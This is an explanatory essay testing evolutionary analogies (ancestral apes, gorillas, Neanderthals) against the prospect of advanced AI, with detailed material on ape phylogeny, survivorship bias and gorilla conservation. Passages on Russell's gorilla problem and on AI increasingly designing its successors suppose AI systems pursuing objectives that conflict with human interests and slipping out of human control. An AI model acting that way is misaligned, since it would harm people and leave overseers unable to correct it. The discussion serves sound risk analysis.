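# Evolutionary analogies for human survival alongside advanced AI

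## What does it mean to compare AI with a stage of evolution?

Evolutionary analogies for human survival use the history of life to predict what will happen to people once artificial intelligence (AI) systems are more capable than humans. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on humans as humans depend on the lower animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) takes Butler's conjecture as the starting point for a mathematical model of whether AI systems will evolve to benefit people. Most of these analogies are far less formal, and they repeatedly draw on ancestral apes, gorillas, Neanderthals, farm animals, and the bacteria that became parts of larger cells.

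The apes of several million years ago are gone, but their line continues in us. In the simplest hopeful version of the comparison, humanity may likewise continue in changed form after AI. Scientific American's 2023 opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* ends with a similar hope, noting that nobody four or five million years ago would have guessed that small-brained, apelike creatures would have descendants who sequence genomes and send probes to the edge of the solar system. Popular Science's *The Human Race Will Come To An End. What’s Next?* describes the end of our species as a gradual metamorphosis into "Cyber sapiens", which people at first don't notice, just as the earliest Neanderthals didn't notice that they had become Neanderthals.

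Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The ape species from which humans descend no longer exists.
2. Its line did not end, because its members had offspring, those offspring had offspring, and after enough generations the offspring were human.
3. So a species can disappear while its line goes on.
4. AI stands to humans roughly as humans stood to those apes.
5. So humans could disappear as a species and humanity could still go on.

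Steps 1 to 3 are sound in outline, although nobody has identified the exact species of ape. The problem is in step 4. The ape line continued through reproduction, with parents passing their genes to children in every generation. The ape case is therefore a fair guide if our successors are people whom medicine and implants have altered over many generations, but not if they are AI systems, which have no parents in that sense. Anyone who wants to apply the conclusion to AI has to name some other link that could connect us to our successors as reproduction connected the apes to us. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, proposes culture, which AI systems inherit from us without our DNA.

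The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that most people understand human extinction as the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, while many futurists count any successors as human, even entirely nonbiological ones. Under the broader definition, our species could disappear in the near future without human extinction having occurred. Two people may therefore agree that human extinction must be avoided even though one wants to preserve the species and the other would be content to see it replaced. The ape argument comforts the second person but describes the loss that worries the first.

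### When an analogy supports its conclusion

An analogical argument takes two cases that are alike in some respects, notes that one of them (the source) has a further feature, and infers that the other (the target) has it too. Counting likenesses is not a sound way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" has among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so, because the likeness has nothing to do with why swans flock.

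In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a test for arguments by analogy, which carry a feature over from a source case to a target case. In the source, that feature must be causally connected to the features the two cases share. The target also must not be known to lack any property or cause that was essential in the source. Critics find the causal requirement too strict as a general rule because it would rule out analogies in mathematics. It would also have ruled out Benjamin Franklin's 1749 guess that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, which he based on a long list of properties shared by lightning and laboratory electricity, without a known mechanism. But a claim about which kinds of creature survive, and why, is a causal claim, so Hesse's test suits evolutionary analogies for AI well.

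The lineage that led from apes to humans continued because its members left offspring. Many other lineages have continued for millions of years in the same way without becoming more intelligent. The most obvious likeness in the ape argument, that a more intelligent kind of being follows a less intelligent one, is therefore irrelevant. The relevant feature is descent through offspring, and whether AI would be related to humans in that way is in doubt.

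The argument still has some value, because an analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation without establishing how probable it is. The ape case shows that a species can disappear without its line ending, but it does not show how likely humans are to get the better outcome. The philosopher John Norton holds that no general rule justifies analogical inferences, and that each one depends on facts specific to the case it is applied to. If he is right, the most important facts here concern AI systems and the people who run them, and palaeontology cannot supply those facts.

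### Five comparisons

Textbooks on reasoning add that several analogies supporting one conclusion make it stronger. The usual evolutionary comparisons do not cooperate, because they support different conclusions:

- On the ancestral ape comparison, humans disappear as a species but a line runs on from them to whatever comes next.
- On the gorilla comparison, humans live on as a separate and weaker species whose fate depends on what a stronger one decides.
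- On the Neanderthal comparison, humans die out as a distinct population and leave a small inheritance inside their successors.
- On the mitochondrion comparison, humans persist as a working part of a larger whole, like the bacteria whose descendants, the mitochondria, now supply energy inside our cells and cannot live outside them.
- On the domestic animal comparison, humans persist, perhaps in great numbers, under conditions that AI systems set for their own purposes.

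The gorilla is the most prominent evolutionary analogy in writing about AI risk. Campanella's *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024) describes a "gorilla problem" that is a persistent worry in the field: the ancestors of gorillas inadvertently gave rise to a physically weaker but cleverer species that then marginalised them, and AI developers may now be doing the same on purpose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) observes that although an unarmed human has no chance against a gorilla, humans entirely control the fate of gorillas as a group.

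"Survival" means something different in nearly every item on the list. *Human Success*, a review on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, distinguishes two kinds of biological success: reproductive success (having many offspring compared with others) and the persistence of a lineage. Farm chickens do very well by the first measure, and the ancestral ape did well by the second. Neither measure covers whether a creature has a good life or any control over what happens to it, which are usually what people have in mind when they ask whether humanity will survive.

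### Lines, splits and disappearances

A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants, and it can continue while the species along it change. Two species have a common ancestor if their lineages, traced back, meet in a single earlier population. The common ancestor of humans and gorillas was neither a human nor a gorilla, and gorillas are our cousins rather than our ancestors. Campanella writes that gorillas stayed at the biological level of the shared ancestor. This is a common mistake, because since the split, gorillas have been evolving for exactly as long as humans have.

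New species arise in two ways. A whole population may change so much over time that biologists give its later members a new name (anagenesis), or a population may split into branches that evolve separately (cladogenesis). In anagenesis the old form turns into the new one, whereas after a split both branches can be alive at once, which raises the question of how the stronger will treat the weaker. *Popular Science*'s metamorphosis assumes change within a single line. However, AI systems are appearing beside humans who remain as they were, which looks more like a split, though "descent" may not be the right word for it.

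When a species disappears but its descendants live on as a different species, biologists call it pseudoextinction, or phyletic extinction. Dinosaurs are the standard example. The dinosaurs of the Mesozoic era are gone, but birds descend from some of them, so the group as a whole is only pseudoextinct. Only a small part of the dinosaur family tree led to birds, however, and other dinosaurs, such as *Triceratops*, have no living descendants. The mammal palaeontologist David Archibald estimated that pseudoextinctions make up as many as 25% of recorded extinctions in three lineages of early mammals, so in at least three quarters of those extinctions the species left no descendants.

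Pseudoextinction is also hard to establish. *Hyracotherium*, a small horse-like animal, is a common example because horses, zebras and donkeys are alive today. But nobody knows whether modern horses descend from it or only share an ancestor with it. When a lineage changes gradually, the date when the old species "ended" also depends partly on where biologists decided to change the name.

### Natural and artificial selection

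Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because some inherited variants leave more copies than others, without anyone choosing them. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respects (inheritance), and different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction). In Darwin's example, if longer legs help a wolf catch prey and its cubs inherit them, long legs spread.

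These conditions don't require genes, or even life. Lewontin stressed that any mechanism of inheritance would do, including a cultural one, and that the variants need not compete for anything scarce. In one of his examples, Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, in a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. One mutant had an advantage over the original RNA only when the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying. That mutant then doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, whereas both doubled every minute without the substance.

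Lewontin later called the three conditions necessary and sufficient, in a 1985 passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. That claim is a little too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples, including populations that meet the conditions but don't change because selection keeps several variants in balance, and populations that evolve even though their variants have equal numbers of offspring, because one variant reproduces twice as fast. The conditions are still a good first check on whether selection could be at work. Whether AI systems meet them is disputed, and may be a matter of degree. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions.

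Artificial selection is the same process with a person deciding which variants reproduce, as breeders of dogs, pigeons and cattle do. Darwin used this comparison to make natural selection believable. By his own account, it made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree" and so worth testing, though some historians read his reasoning differently. The comparison is a good model for other analogies because unequal breeding and inheritance, which cause the change in farm animals, also occur in the wild. Darwin's argument did not depend on the breeder's intentions, which have no counterpart there.

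Here, a selector is whatever determines which variants are copied, such as a climate, a breeder, a market, a training process or an AI system. Many selectors are more deliberate than nature but less deliberate than a breeder. Spiegelman's team chose what went into the test tube but did not pick the winning molecule. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process in social media, where companies keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention and drop the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result survival of the most addictive, and it occurs whether or not anyone intended to make the algorithms addictive.

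### How people make an AI model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units whose connections each have a numerical strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they run the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance when the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, penalise others, and alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. People then choose which models to release, update and retire, and how many copies to run.

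Only part of AI development resembles selection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights of one network, which is closer to an animal learning than to a population evolving. Selection among variants happens when companies and customers choose between finished models, and when developers base new models on the most successful of the previous generation.

### What is selecting, and who has control?

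It helps to ask of every comparison what does the selecting and who has control, meaning the power to decide which systems are copied, changed or stopped. The selector and whoever has control can be different. The environment selected among ancestral apes, and nobody had control. A sheep breeder both selects and has control. Nobody breeds wild gorillas, so selection among them is still natural, but people decide whether they have a forest to live in.

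Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are selected by their users or by competition between companies. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection promotes selfishness, whereas people select AI systems for being useful to them, so there is no reason to expect those systems to want to dominate anyone. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that humans have "only nominal influence" over the choice, since a company that passes over the most competitive system loses ground to one that adopts it. Both may be partly right, because user preferences and competition can favour the same system in some cases and different systems in others.

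For now, it is easier to say who has control. Lo and Zhao write that humans still have considerable influence over which AI systems are deployed, funded and replicated. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise says that people decide which systems receive computing resources, and hence which AI lineages grow. It qualifies this with "at least initially", because AI systems already do a substantial and growing share of the work of designing their successors. Sheep never helped choose the shepherd's methods and apes did not design humans, but people can still decide how much of this selection to hand over to AI systems.

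## Did the apes that gave rise to humans survive?

The apes that gave rise to humans also gave rise to chimpanzees and bonobos. They probably lived in Africa between five and ten million years ago, and nobody has found a fossil that specialists agree belongs to them. Biologists reconstruct them from the DNA and anatomy of living apes and from fossils of older and younger apes. Once "survive" is defined, this evidence can mostly settle whether they survived. It also shows roughly how other ape lines fared, which people who take comfort from the evolutionary analogy rarely ask about.

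### When the lines split

When two populations stop interbreeding, each builds up its own mutations, so their genomes grow more different over time. Researchers convert those differences into years using an estimated mutation rate or the ages of fossils. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) assembled nearly complete genomes of the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two orangutan species and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. Earlier versions had gaps in the most repetitive stretches. The team estimated that the human and chimpanzee lines split 5.5–6.3 million years ago, after the gorilla line branched off 10.6–10.9 million years ago and the orangutan line 18.2–19.6 million years ago.

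These narrow ranges understate the uncertainty. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, an earlier paper from the same project, puts the three splits at about 7, 9 and 17 million years ago. Almécija, Hammond and colleagues (2021), in *Fossil apes and human evolution*, date the human–chimpanzee split to 9.3–6.5 million years ago and warn that the fossils used to calibrate such dates are hard to place on the family tree. The order of the splits is still secure, and chimpanzees are more closely related to us than to gorillas.

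Almécija and colleagues argue that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was unlike any living ape, and they reject using the chimpanzee as a stand-in for it, as many researchers have done. Chimpanzees do seem to have kept the ancestor's brain size, body size and foot shape. But the earliest members of the human line look more like older, less specialised apes in the proportions of their hands and pelvis and the shape of their thigh bone, so chimpanzees have probably changed in those features.

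In Almécija and colleagues' reconstruction, this ancestor held its body upright, climbed tree trunks well and lived in some kind of woodland, probably eating a more varied diet than chimpanzees do. Males were larger than females and had big, sharp canines. Its mental abilities were like those of living great apes, and it probably had a complex social life and traditions of tool use. *Evidence of a chimpanzee-sized ancestor of humans* (Grabowski and Jungers, 2017) supports the estimate that it was about the size of a chimpanzee.

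Researchers still disagree about how the ancestor moved. *African ape carpal morphology is not too specialized to represent the ancestral hominin carpus* describes a growing consensus that it climbed vertically or hung from branches, but whether it also walked on its knuckles remains open. Researchers also disagree about whether its foot was more like an ape's or a monkey's. That may matter less than it seems, because in *A kinematic convergence in ape and monkey vertical climbing*, Fannin, Pape and McGraw (2026) found that wild sooty mangabeys, a kind of monkey, bend the middle of the foot to an extraordinary degree and resemble apes in how they climb.

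### Four senses of survival

The individual ancestral apes are all dead. People who ask whether humanity will survive AI often also want to know whether they and their children will. The ape case can't reassure them about that, because a lineage can continue even if none of its members live past the age at which they raise young.

The species is gone too, although it may have disappeared without being killed off. Its population split, and both parts changed so much that a biologist would not assign any of their living members to the original species. This is called pseudoextinction, and its date depends on whether one counts the species as ending when its population split or only when its members looked different enough to need a new name.

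Copies of some of the ancestors' genes survive. The ancestral population carried several variants of many stretches of DNA. Yoo and colleagues estimate its effective size at about 198,000, meaning it had about as much genetic variation as an idealised population with that many breeding individuals. When the population split, each branch inherited a mixture of these variants and then lost different ones, largely by chance. As a result, some stretches of human DNA are closer to the gorilla's version than to the chimpanzee's, even though chimpanzees are our nearer relatives. Biologists call this incomplete lineage sorting. Yoo and colleagues found it across an average of 39.5% of the genome outside the sex chromosomes. In *Phenotypic signatures of incomplete lineage sorting in hominids*, Blom, Hipsley and Zhang (2025) put the affected share of the human genome at more than a third, and note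 that nobody yet knows what effect this has had on our bodies.

A few gene variants have lasted a very long time. Yoo and colleagues studied genes that help the immune system recognise infections, and found that a single living ape species can carry different versions of them. Some of these versions diverged as much as 14 million years ago, well before humans and chimpanzees separated. Selection can keep several versions of such genes in circulation, and they pass from older species to newer ones as species arise and disappear. Other parts of the genome have changed much more. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome can't be matched piece for piece with another ape's, partly because repetitive regions are technically hard to align and partly because evolution has duplicated, deleted and rearranged so much DNA.

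The fourth candidate, the traits that the ancestors would have valued, is the hardest to judge because we can't know what they valued. If we go by what apes spend their effort on, much has survived, including close social bonds, care of the young, clever ways of getting food, and tool use. Humans have also kept older primate traits such as grasping hands, colour vision and depth perception. But they have lost the sharpened canines, and this loss belongs to one of only two sets of anatomical features that Almécija and colleagues list as shared by all members of the human line and distinctive to it. In most monkeys and apes, those teeth are associated with fighting between males, so ancestral males might well have valued them, if they could value anything about their own bodies.

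What the ancestral apes wanted overlaps with what survived. Apes that wanted food, safety and offspring tended to leave more descendants than apes that did not, so natural selection preserved those desires along with the line. Selection kept what helped the apes reproduce, whether or not they cared about it. If something other than natural selection determined what came after us, we would not have this reason to expect an overlap. Whether it would be good enough for humanity to continue in a different form is a moral question that we cannot settle with fossils.

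### About 260,000 generations

If the human and chimpanzee lines split 6.5 million years ago and we assume a round figure of 25 years per generation, 260,000 generations separate us from the common ancestor (6,500,000 ÷ 25). Generations of 20 years would make it 325,000, and generations of 30 years about 217,000. Yoo and colleagues' dates for the split give 220,000–252,000 with 25-year generations. The argument works with any of these numbers.

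In each of those generations, parents raised offspring much like themselves. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of roughly 400 cubic centimetres and a modern human's roughly 1,350. If the ancestor's brain was the size of a chimpanzee's, the average increase was less than 0.004 cubic centimetres per generation. The change was uneven. Upright walking and smaller canines came early, and brains grew mostly in the last two million years or so. But even if the whole increase happened in two million years, or 80,000 generations, the average was about 0.012 cubic centimetres per generation, far less than the ordinary difference between two siblings.

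No mother in this lineage gave birth to a child of a different species. Children took their parents' places, as they do now, but they had depended on their parents to grow up and did not displace them as a rival species.

This is gentle only if we consider our direct ancestors and ignore their contemporaries. In every generation some individuals left fewer offspring than others, often because they died young. Whole species related to our ancestors also went extinct, and competition from rivals may have contributed. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) examines hominins, the members of the human line since its split from the chimpanzee line. It reports that the rate at which new hominin species appeared is consistent with a limit on how many could exist at once. This pattern suggests that hominin species competed with each other, so any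 that were displaced were displaced by close relatives.

The apes that gave rise to humans changed in very many small steps, with each generation raising the next. A change from humans to AI systems within a few decades would take one or two human generations, and there is no precedent for that in the ape record.

### How many ape lines lasted?

Gradual change does not protect a lineage from extinction. The ape lineages that died out had also changed in small steps from parent to child.

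Most of the known fossil apes come from the Miocene, the period from about 23 to 5.3 million years ago. Almécija and colleagues count more than 50 genera (groups of closely related species, such as *Gorilla* or *Homo*) and five surviving lineages: gibbons, orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees (with bonobos) and humans. Becoming Human's *Fossil apes* similarly contrasts as many as 50 Miocene genera with eight living ones, and adds that hunting, habitat loss and climate change now endanger the living apes other than humans.

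A newer and stricter count is lower. Urciuoli and Alba (2023), in *Systematics of Miocene apes*, accept up to 56 species in 35 genera. They leave out the early hominins, apes from before and after the Miocene, and several small primates that may not have been apes at all. Researchers have since named at least three more genera:

- *Anadoluvius*, from an 8.7-million-year-old site in Turkey, which *A new ape from Türkiye and the radiation of late Miocene hominines* introduces.
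- *Buronius*, a small ape from Bavaria, the subject of *Buronius manfredschmidi*.
- *Masripithecus*, known from a jaw found in Egyptian rocks 17–18 million years old, which NHM's *Meet Masripithecus* (2026) describes.

That would make 38 if specialists accept all three. The total depends heavily on how finely they divide the fossils. As Urciuoli and Alba recount, an influential revision in 1965 put most of the large fossil apes into just seven species of a single genus. The same revision mistakenly treated *Ramapithecus*, an Asian ape, as an early member of the human line. Later fossils showed it was the same animal as *Sivapithecus*, which most specialists now place closer to orangutans.

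Dividing five surviving lines by 50 genera gives 10%, but this is not a reliable survival rate because several fossil genera may lie one after another along the same surviving line, and nobody knows how many do. According to Almécija and colleagues, researchers have yet to find reasonably complete fossils that everyone accepts as early gorillas or chimpanzees. The genera also lived at different times over almost 18 million years, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a single starting group from which five lines survived. Urciuoli and Alba find peaks of diversity at about 21–20 and 9–8 million years ago, with far fewer species in between and an abrupt decline after the second peak.

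A better method is to pick a date and count how many of the ape species alive then have descendants today. If gibbons separated from the other living apes about 20 million years ago, as the sex chromosome paper estimates, then just before that split a single species was the ancestor of every ape and human now alive. Three families of early African apes lived at the time, and each eventually included several genera. Leaving aside possible interbreeding, only one of the ape species alive then has living descendants.

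The odds of survival look better at the later peak. About 8.7 million years ago, by Yoo and colleagues' dates, there were four lines with living descendants: gibbons, orangutans, gorillas, and the line that humans and chimpanzees still shared. Fossils from within half a million years of that date include at least six genera (*Sivapithecus*, *Khoratpithecus*, *Indopithecus*, *Ouranopithecus*, *Samburupithecus* and *Anadoluvius*), none of which is an agreed ancestor of a living ape. That gives a very rough tally of four survivors in ten, and any undiscovered extinct genus would lower it. The base rate of survival is lower the further back one starts, as expected if every line runs some risk of extinction in every period.

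Many extinct ape genera are probably still undiscovered. Buehler (2026), in *Modern apes may have actually evolved in North Africa or the Middle East*, notes that most early ape fossils come from East Africa, so a jaw from Egypt could change ideas about where modern apes began. We know all or nearly all the living lineages, but we know of an extinct one only if someone has found its bones or traces of its DNA, so gaps in the record make survival look more common than it was.

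DNA evidence supports the same conclusion. *Ghosts of extinct apes* (2024) notes that the lines of the living African apes are 6 to 12 million years old, yet the diversity within each living species goes back less than a million years. If many side branches had survived, some of today's populations would have been separate for much longer than that. The paper infers a high rate of extinction, although Africa has produced almost no fossils of these lines. Hawks, in *Tracing the genetic histories of ghost apes*, describes work on eastern gorillas, whose genomes contain DNA from a vanished population that nobody has identified in the fossil record. The human branch has left many more fossils, about 6,000 specimens from up to 31 species, of which only one is alive today.

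Few of these extinctions seem to have been caused by a more intelligent rival. Before the discovery of *Buronius*, no European site had yielded more than one kind of fossil ape, which suggests that the European genera seldom lived side by side. Urciuoli and Alba link the great decline to a cooler, drier climate that replaced forest with open country. Almécija and colleagues discuss the idea that great apes fell into a "specialization trap", in which they evolved better minds and better climbing to keep finding fruit in dense forest and so came to depend on it. If this is right, intelligence helped these apes for a while, but many still died out when the forest disappeared.

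### Why a survivor's own history misleads

Every one of our ancestors lived long enough to have a child. The same is true of every surviving line, so this record is not evidence that the human line is unusually durable. Treating it as evidence is a form of survivorship bias that can be called "hindsight selection", because only members of the lines that lasted are there to look back.

Suppose that 50 ape lines exist at some date and 5 of them survive to the present. An observer in one of the five traces her ancestry and finds that every generation left descendants. She would find the same thing if 45 lines had survived. Her ancestry therefore cannot help her decide whether the survival rate was 10% or 90%, and she has to look for fossils of the other lines to find out.

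The fact that some line survived is slightly more informative. If each of the 50 lines independently has a chance *s* of lasting, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁵⁰. This is about 99.5% when *s* is 10% and nearly 100% when *s* is 90%, but only about 39% when *s* is 1%. A survivor is therefore evidence against very low survival rates, but it barely helps distinguish moderate rates from high ones.

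An unbroken run of 260,000 generations does not show that the long-term risk of failure is negligible either, though the risk to the next generation may be. A line with a 1 in 113,000 chance of ending in each generation has only a 10% chance of lasting for 260,000 of them. This danger would be too small for any generation to notice, yet it would end nine in ten such lines and leave the rest with unbroken records.

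The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees has descendants in three living species, which is enough to prove that a line of descent can outlast the species it came from. Showing that a particular line will probably last would require a set of lines chosen without regard to whether they survived, and the human line is being discussed only because it did.

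## Are humans more like the ancestors, the gorillas or the Neanderthals?

Whether evolution offers people any comfort about AI depends partly on whether humans are compared to an ancestor or a cousin of the stronger species. Unlike an ancestor, a cousin has no descendants in the stronger species, however well that species does. Gorillas are our cousins, and Neanderthals mostly are too, but people discussing AI have treated both as if they were our ancestors.

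### Russell's gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the gorilla problem in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Humans became too intelligent for any other primate to compete with or control, and gorillas' future has since depended on what humans allow. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines more intelligent than they are. In a 2023 interview with CNN, Russell posed the question without the analogy: "how do human beings maintain power over those systems forever?"

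The gorillas' situation is a real case in which a more intelligent species gained control over the fate of another, but it doesn't explain why machines would use their power against us. Russell's explanation, which doesn't depend on the gorilla comparison, is misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives that conflict with human interests. As such systems become more capable, Russell told CNN, people end up in something like a chess match against them.

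The argument would work just as well with tigers, so it doesn't require gorillas to have produced humans. The parentage makes the story a warning about harm we might bring on ourselves, but retellings can get it wrong. In Campanella's retelling, which the Taipei Times also printed, the ancestors of gorillas brought about "their own marginalization" by producing us. Those ancestors were ours too, so calling them "the ancestors of gorillas" is accurate but suggests that the gorilla side of the family produced us. They had also been dead for millions of years before humans marginalised anyone. The animals we marginalised are the living gorillas, which never produced a human.

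The split was not a disaster for the ancestral apes, whose living descendants include about eight billion humans as well as the gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos. Campanella's version combines the ancestor's responsibility with the cousin's fate, although no ape ever had both. People who built AI systems and then lost control to them would have both, so the composite describes Russell's worry quite well. It is not evidence that this outcome is likely, because it combines the histories of two different animals.

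### The present state of gorillas and chimpanzees

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) ranks species by their risk of extinction in its Red List. IUCN (2016) classed the western gorilla, one of the two gorilla species, as Critically Endangered, the last category before extinction in the wild. Western gorillas probably numbered a few hundred thousand at the time, but hunting and Ebola outbreaks had reduced the western lowland subspecies, which makes up nearly all of them, by almost 19% between 2005 and 2013.

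Eastern gorillas are much scarcer. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Eastern gorilla now critically endangered new report says* gives an IUCN estimate of about 5,000, roughly 70% fewer than twenty years earlier. Grauer's gorilla, an eastern subspecies in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had declined by 77%, according to NHPR's *World's Largest Ape Listed As Critically Endangered; Pandas Upgraded To 'Vulnerable'* (2016). Gorilla Organization's *Gorillas stay stable, but remain "Critically-Endangered"*, a summary of a later Red List update, reports a projected decline of more than 80% in the eastern species over three generations. Without intervention, only 14% of the 1994 population would remain in 20 years.

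Chimpanzees and bonobos are in the next category down, Endangered. Discover Wildlife's *Giant panda population on the rise while eastern gorillas face extinction* names illegal hunting and habitat loss as substantial threats to all the great apes. Probably few of the people responsible want apes to disappear. Hunters want meat or money, growing human populations need land, and armed conflict makes the remaining forest hard to protect. This fits Russell's idea of misalignment, since most of the harm comes from people pursuing aims that have little to do with gorillas.

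### Living on another species' goodwill

Mountain gorillas, the other eastern subspecies, have done much better. Officials quoted in allAfrica's *Uganda: Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063* (2026) compare the current figure of 1,063 with about 300 in 1990. According to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), that figure combines censuses from 2015 and 2018, and early results from the latest census show further growth. In 2018 the IUCN moved mountain gorillas from Critically Endangered to Endangered. Someone quoted in Discover Wildlife's *Mountain gorillas no longer Critically Endangered* called the work behind this "extreme conservation".

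So a weaker species can survive even when a stronger one controls its habitat. But goodwill only partly explains the gorillas' survival. Nearby communities receive a share of what tourists pay to see them. Joward Baluku, a Ugandan wildlife official, told Xinhua that this encourages people to see the animals as a source of livelihood and less as a threat.

The protection is also uneven. Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species, and humans have power over both, yet the mountain gorilla population grew while Grauer's gorillas lost three quarters of their number. The difference seems to have more to do with where people fought, hunted and paid for conservation than with anything the gorillas did. Many humans wish gorillas well, but this has not been enough to protect Grauer's gorillas from hunters. If AI systems differed as much in their attitudes to us, the friendly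 ones would have to restrain the others to keep us safe.

Even the successful population lives within limits that people set. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) reports that gorilla numbers in Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park are growing but their forest is not. Tourists bring money but can also bring diseases, which Baluku counts among the biggest threats. allAfrica's *Uganda: Gorilla Tourism At Risk* (2026) describes an assessment, drawing on 250 respondents in Uganda and Rwanda, that found gaps in the enforcement of rules for visitors. The gorillas have no say in any of this. Mountain gorillas are considered a conservation success with a little over a thousand animals, but few people would call it a success if only that many humans were left.

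### Neanderthals did not give rise to us

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel suggested to Sutton, a computer scientist, that some possible future humans would worry us even without AI. Sutton, who considers succession to AI or to altered humans inevitable, asked whether Patel was thinking that "maybe we are like the Neanderthals that give rise to Homo sapiens". Patel replied, "Something like that." Sutton was rephrasing Patel's worry and didn't base an argument on the comparison, but its biology is wrong.

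Modern humans originated in Africa, and Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia. Neither descended from the other. Reich's *Hypothesis* (2026) dates their separation to 825,000–694,000 years ago, while other estimates are closer to 500,000 or 600,000. The two populations had children together much later, so most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa have 1–2% Neanderthal DNA, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024). Neanderthals are therefore among the ancestors of most people alive, but they contributed only a small part of anyone's genome.

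DNA had also moved in the opposite direction much earlier. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* finds that relatives of early modern humans contributed DNA to Neanderthals about 200,000 years ago. Reich puts this contribution at roughly 5% of the Neanderthal genome. Neanderthals also inherited Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA (a small, separate set of genes that mothers pass on) from the human lineage.

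To explain this, Reich proposes that people with a new way of making stone tools spread into Europe 400,000–250,000 years ago and interbred with the locals. In Reich's simulation, each of 400 territories can support 20 locals or 40 newcomers, and the newcomers start in one corner. At the frontier they are outnumbered, so they have many children with locals, and those children settle the next territory. After the newcomers have crossed the whole map, no separate local groups are left, but most of the newcomers' DNA is gone too. The simulation shows only that this could happen, and it accounts for the mitochondrial DNA only if the newcomers' version has a fitness advantage of at least about 5%.

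If Reich is right, an early branch of the human line helped give rise to the Neanderthals, so Sutton's sentence would be closer to the truth in reverse. The group that takes over a territory can also end up contributing the smaller share of the genes. The 1–2% of our DNA that comes from Neanderthals is therefore one of several possible results of absorption, and we can't use it to predict how much of a weaker population usually survives.

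### What the survivors kept

Each generation breaks inherited stretches of DNA into shorter pieces, so the length of the Neanderthal pieces in an ancient genome indicates how many generations earlier the interbreeding happened. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) used this method on more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and attributed the vast majority of the Neanderthal contribution to one extended period, 50,500–43,500 years ago.

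Children of Neanderthals and modern humans seem to have been rare. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, simulated the spread of hunter-gatherers and later of farmers across Europe and compared the results with DNA from 715 ancient Europeans. In the simulation that fit best, fewer than 0.8% of contacts between Neanderthals and modern humans produced fertile offspring. For contacts between hunter-gatherers and farmers, the figure was around 5%, though that estimate is much less certain.

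The Neanderthal share may have been as high as 6–10% in the first few generations, and then fell quickly over the next 10 to 20 as selection removed harmful variants. Large regions of our genome now contain no Neanderthal DNA. Some Neanderthal variants that became common affect immunity, skin pigmentation and metabolism, and probably helped people live outside Africa. Much of the remaining Neanderthal DNA seems to have persisted because it did little harm. As with the ancestral apes, what survived did not depend on what a Neanderthal would have wanted to preserve.

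### Disappearance by dilution

Neanderthals might have disappeared because modern humans absorbed them, which would also explain why we have some of their DNA. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, imagine many Neanderthal tribes of constant size that small groups of modern humans repeatedly join. The newcomers come from a population too large to run out and mate freely with the residents, and neither group's genes give any advantage.

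If newcomers make up a share *m* of the breeding adults after each wave, the Neanderthal share of the gene copies after *n* waves is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If *m* is 2% and a wave arrives every century, the Neanderthal share falls to about 13% after 10,000 years (100 waves) and to 0.5% after about 26,000 years (262 waves). At that point, 99% of adults have two modern human copies of any given gene, which Amadei and colleagues count as nearly complete replacement. They find that replacement takes 10,000–30,000 years if waves arrive every 50 to 150 years and newcomers make up 0.8–8% of the adults.

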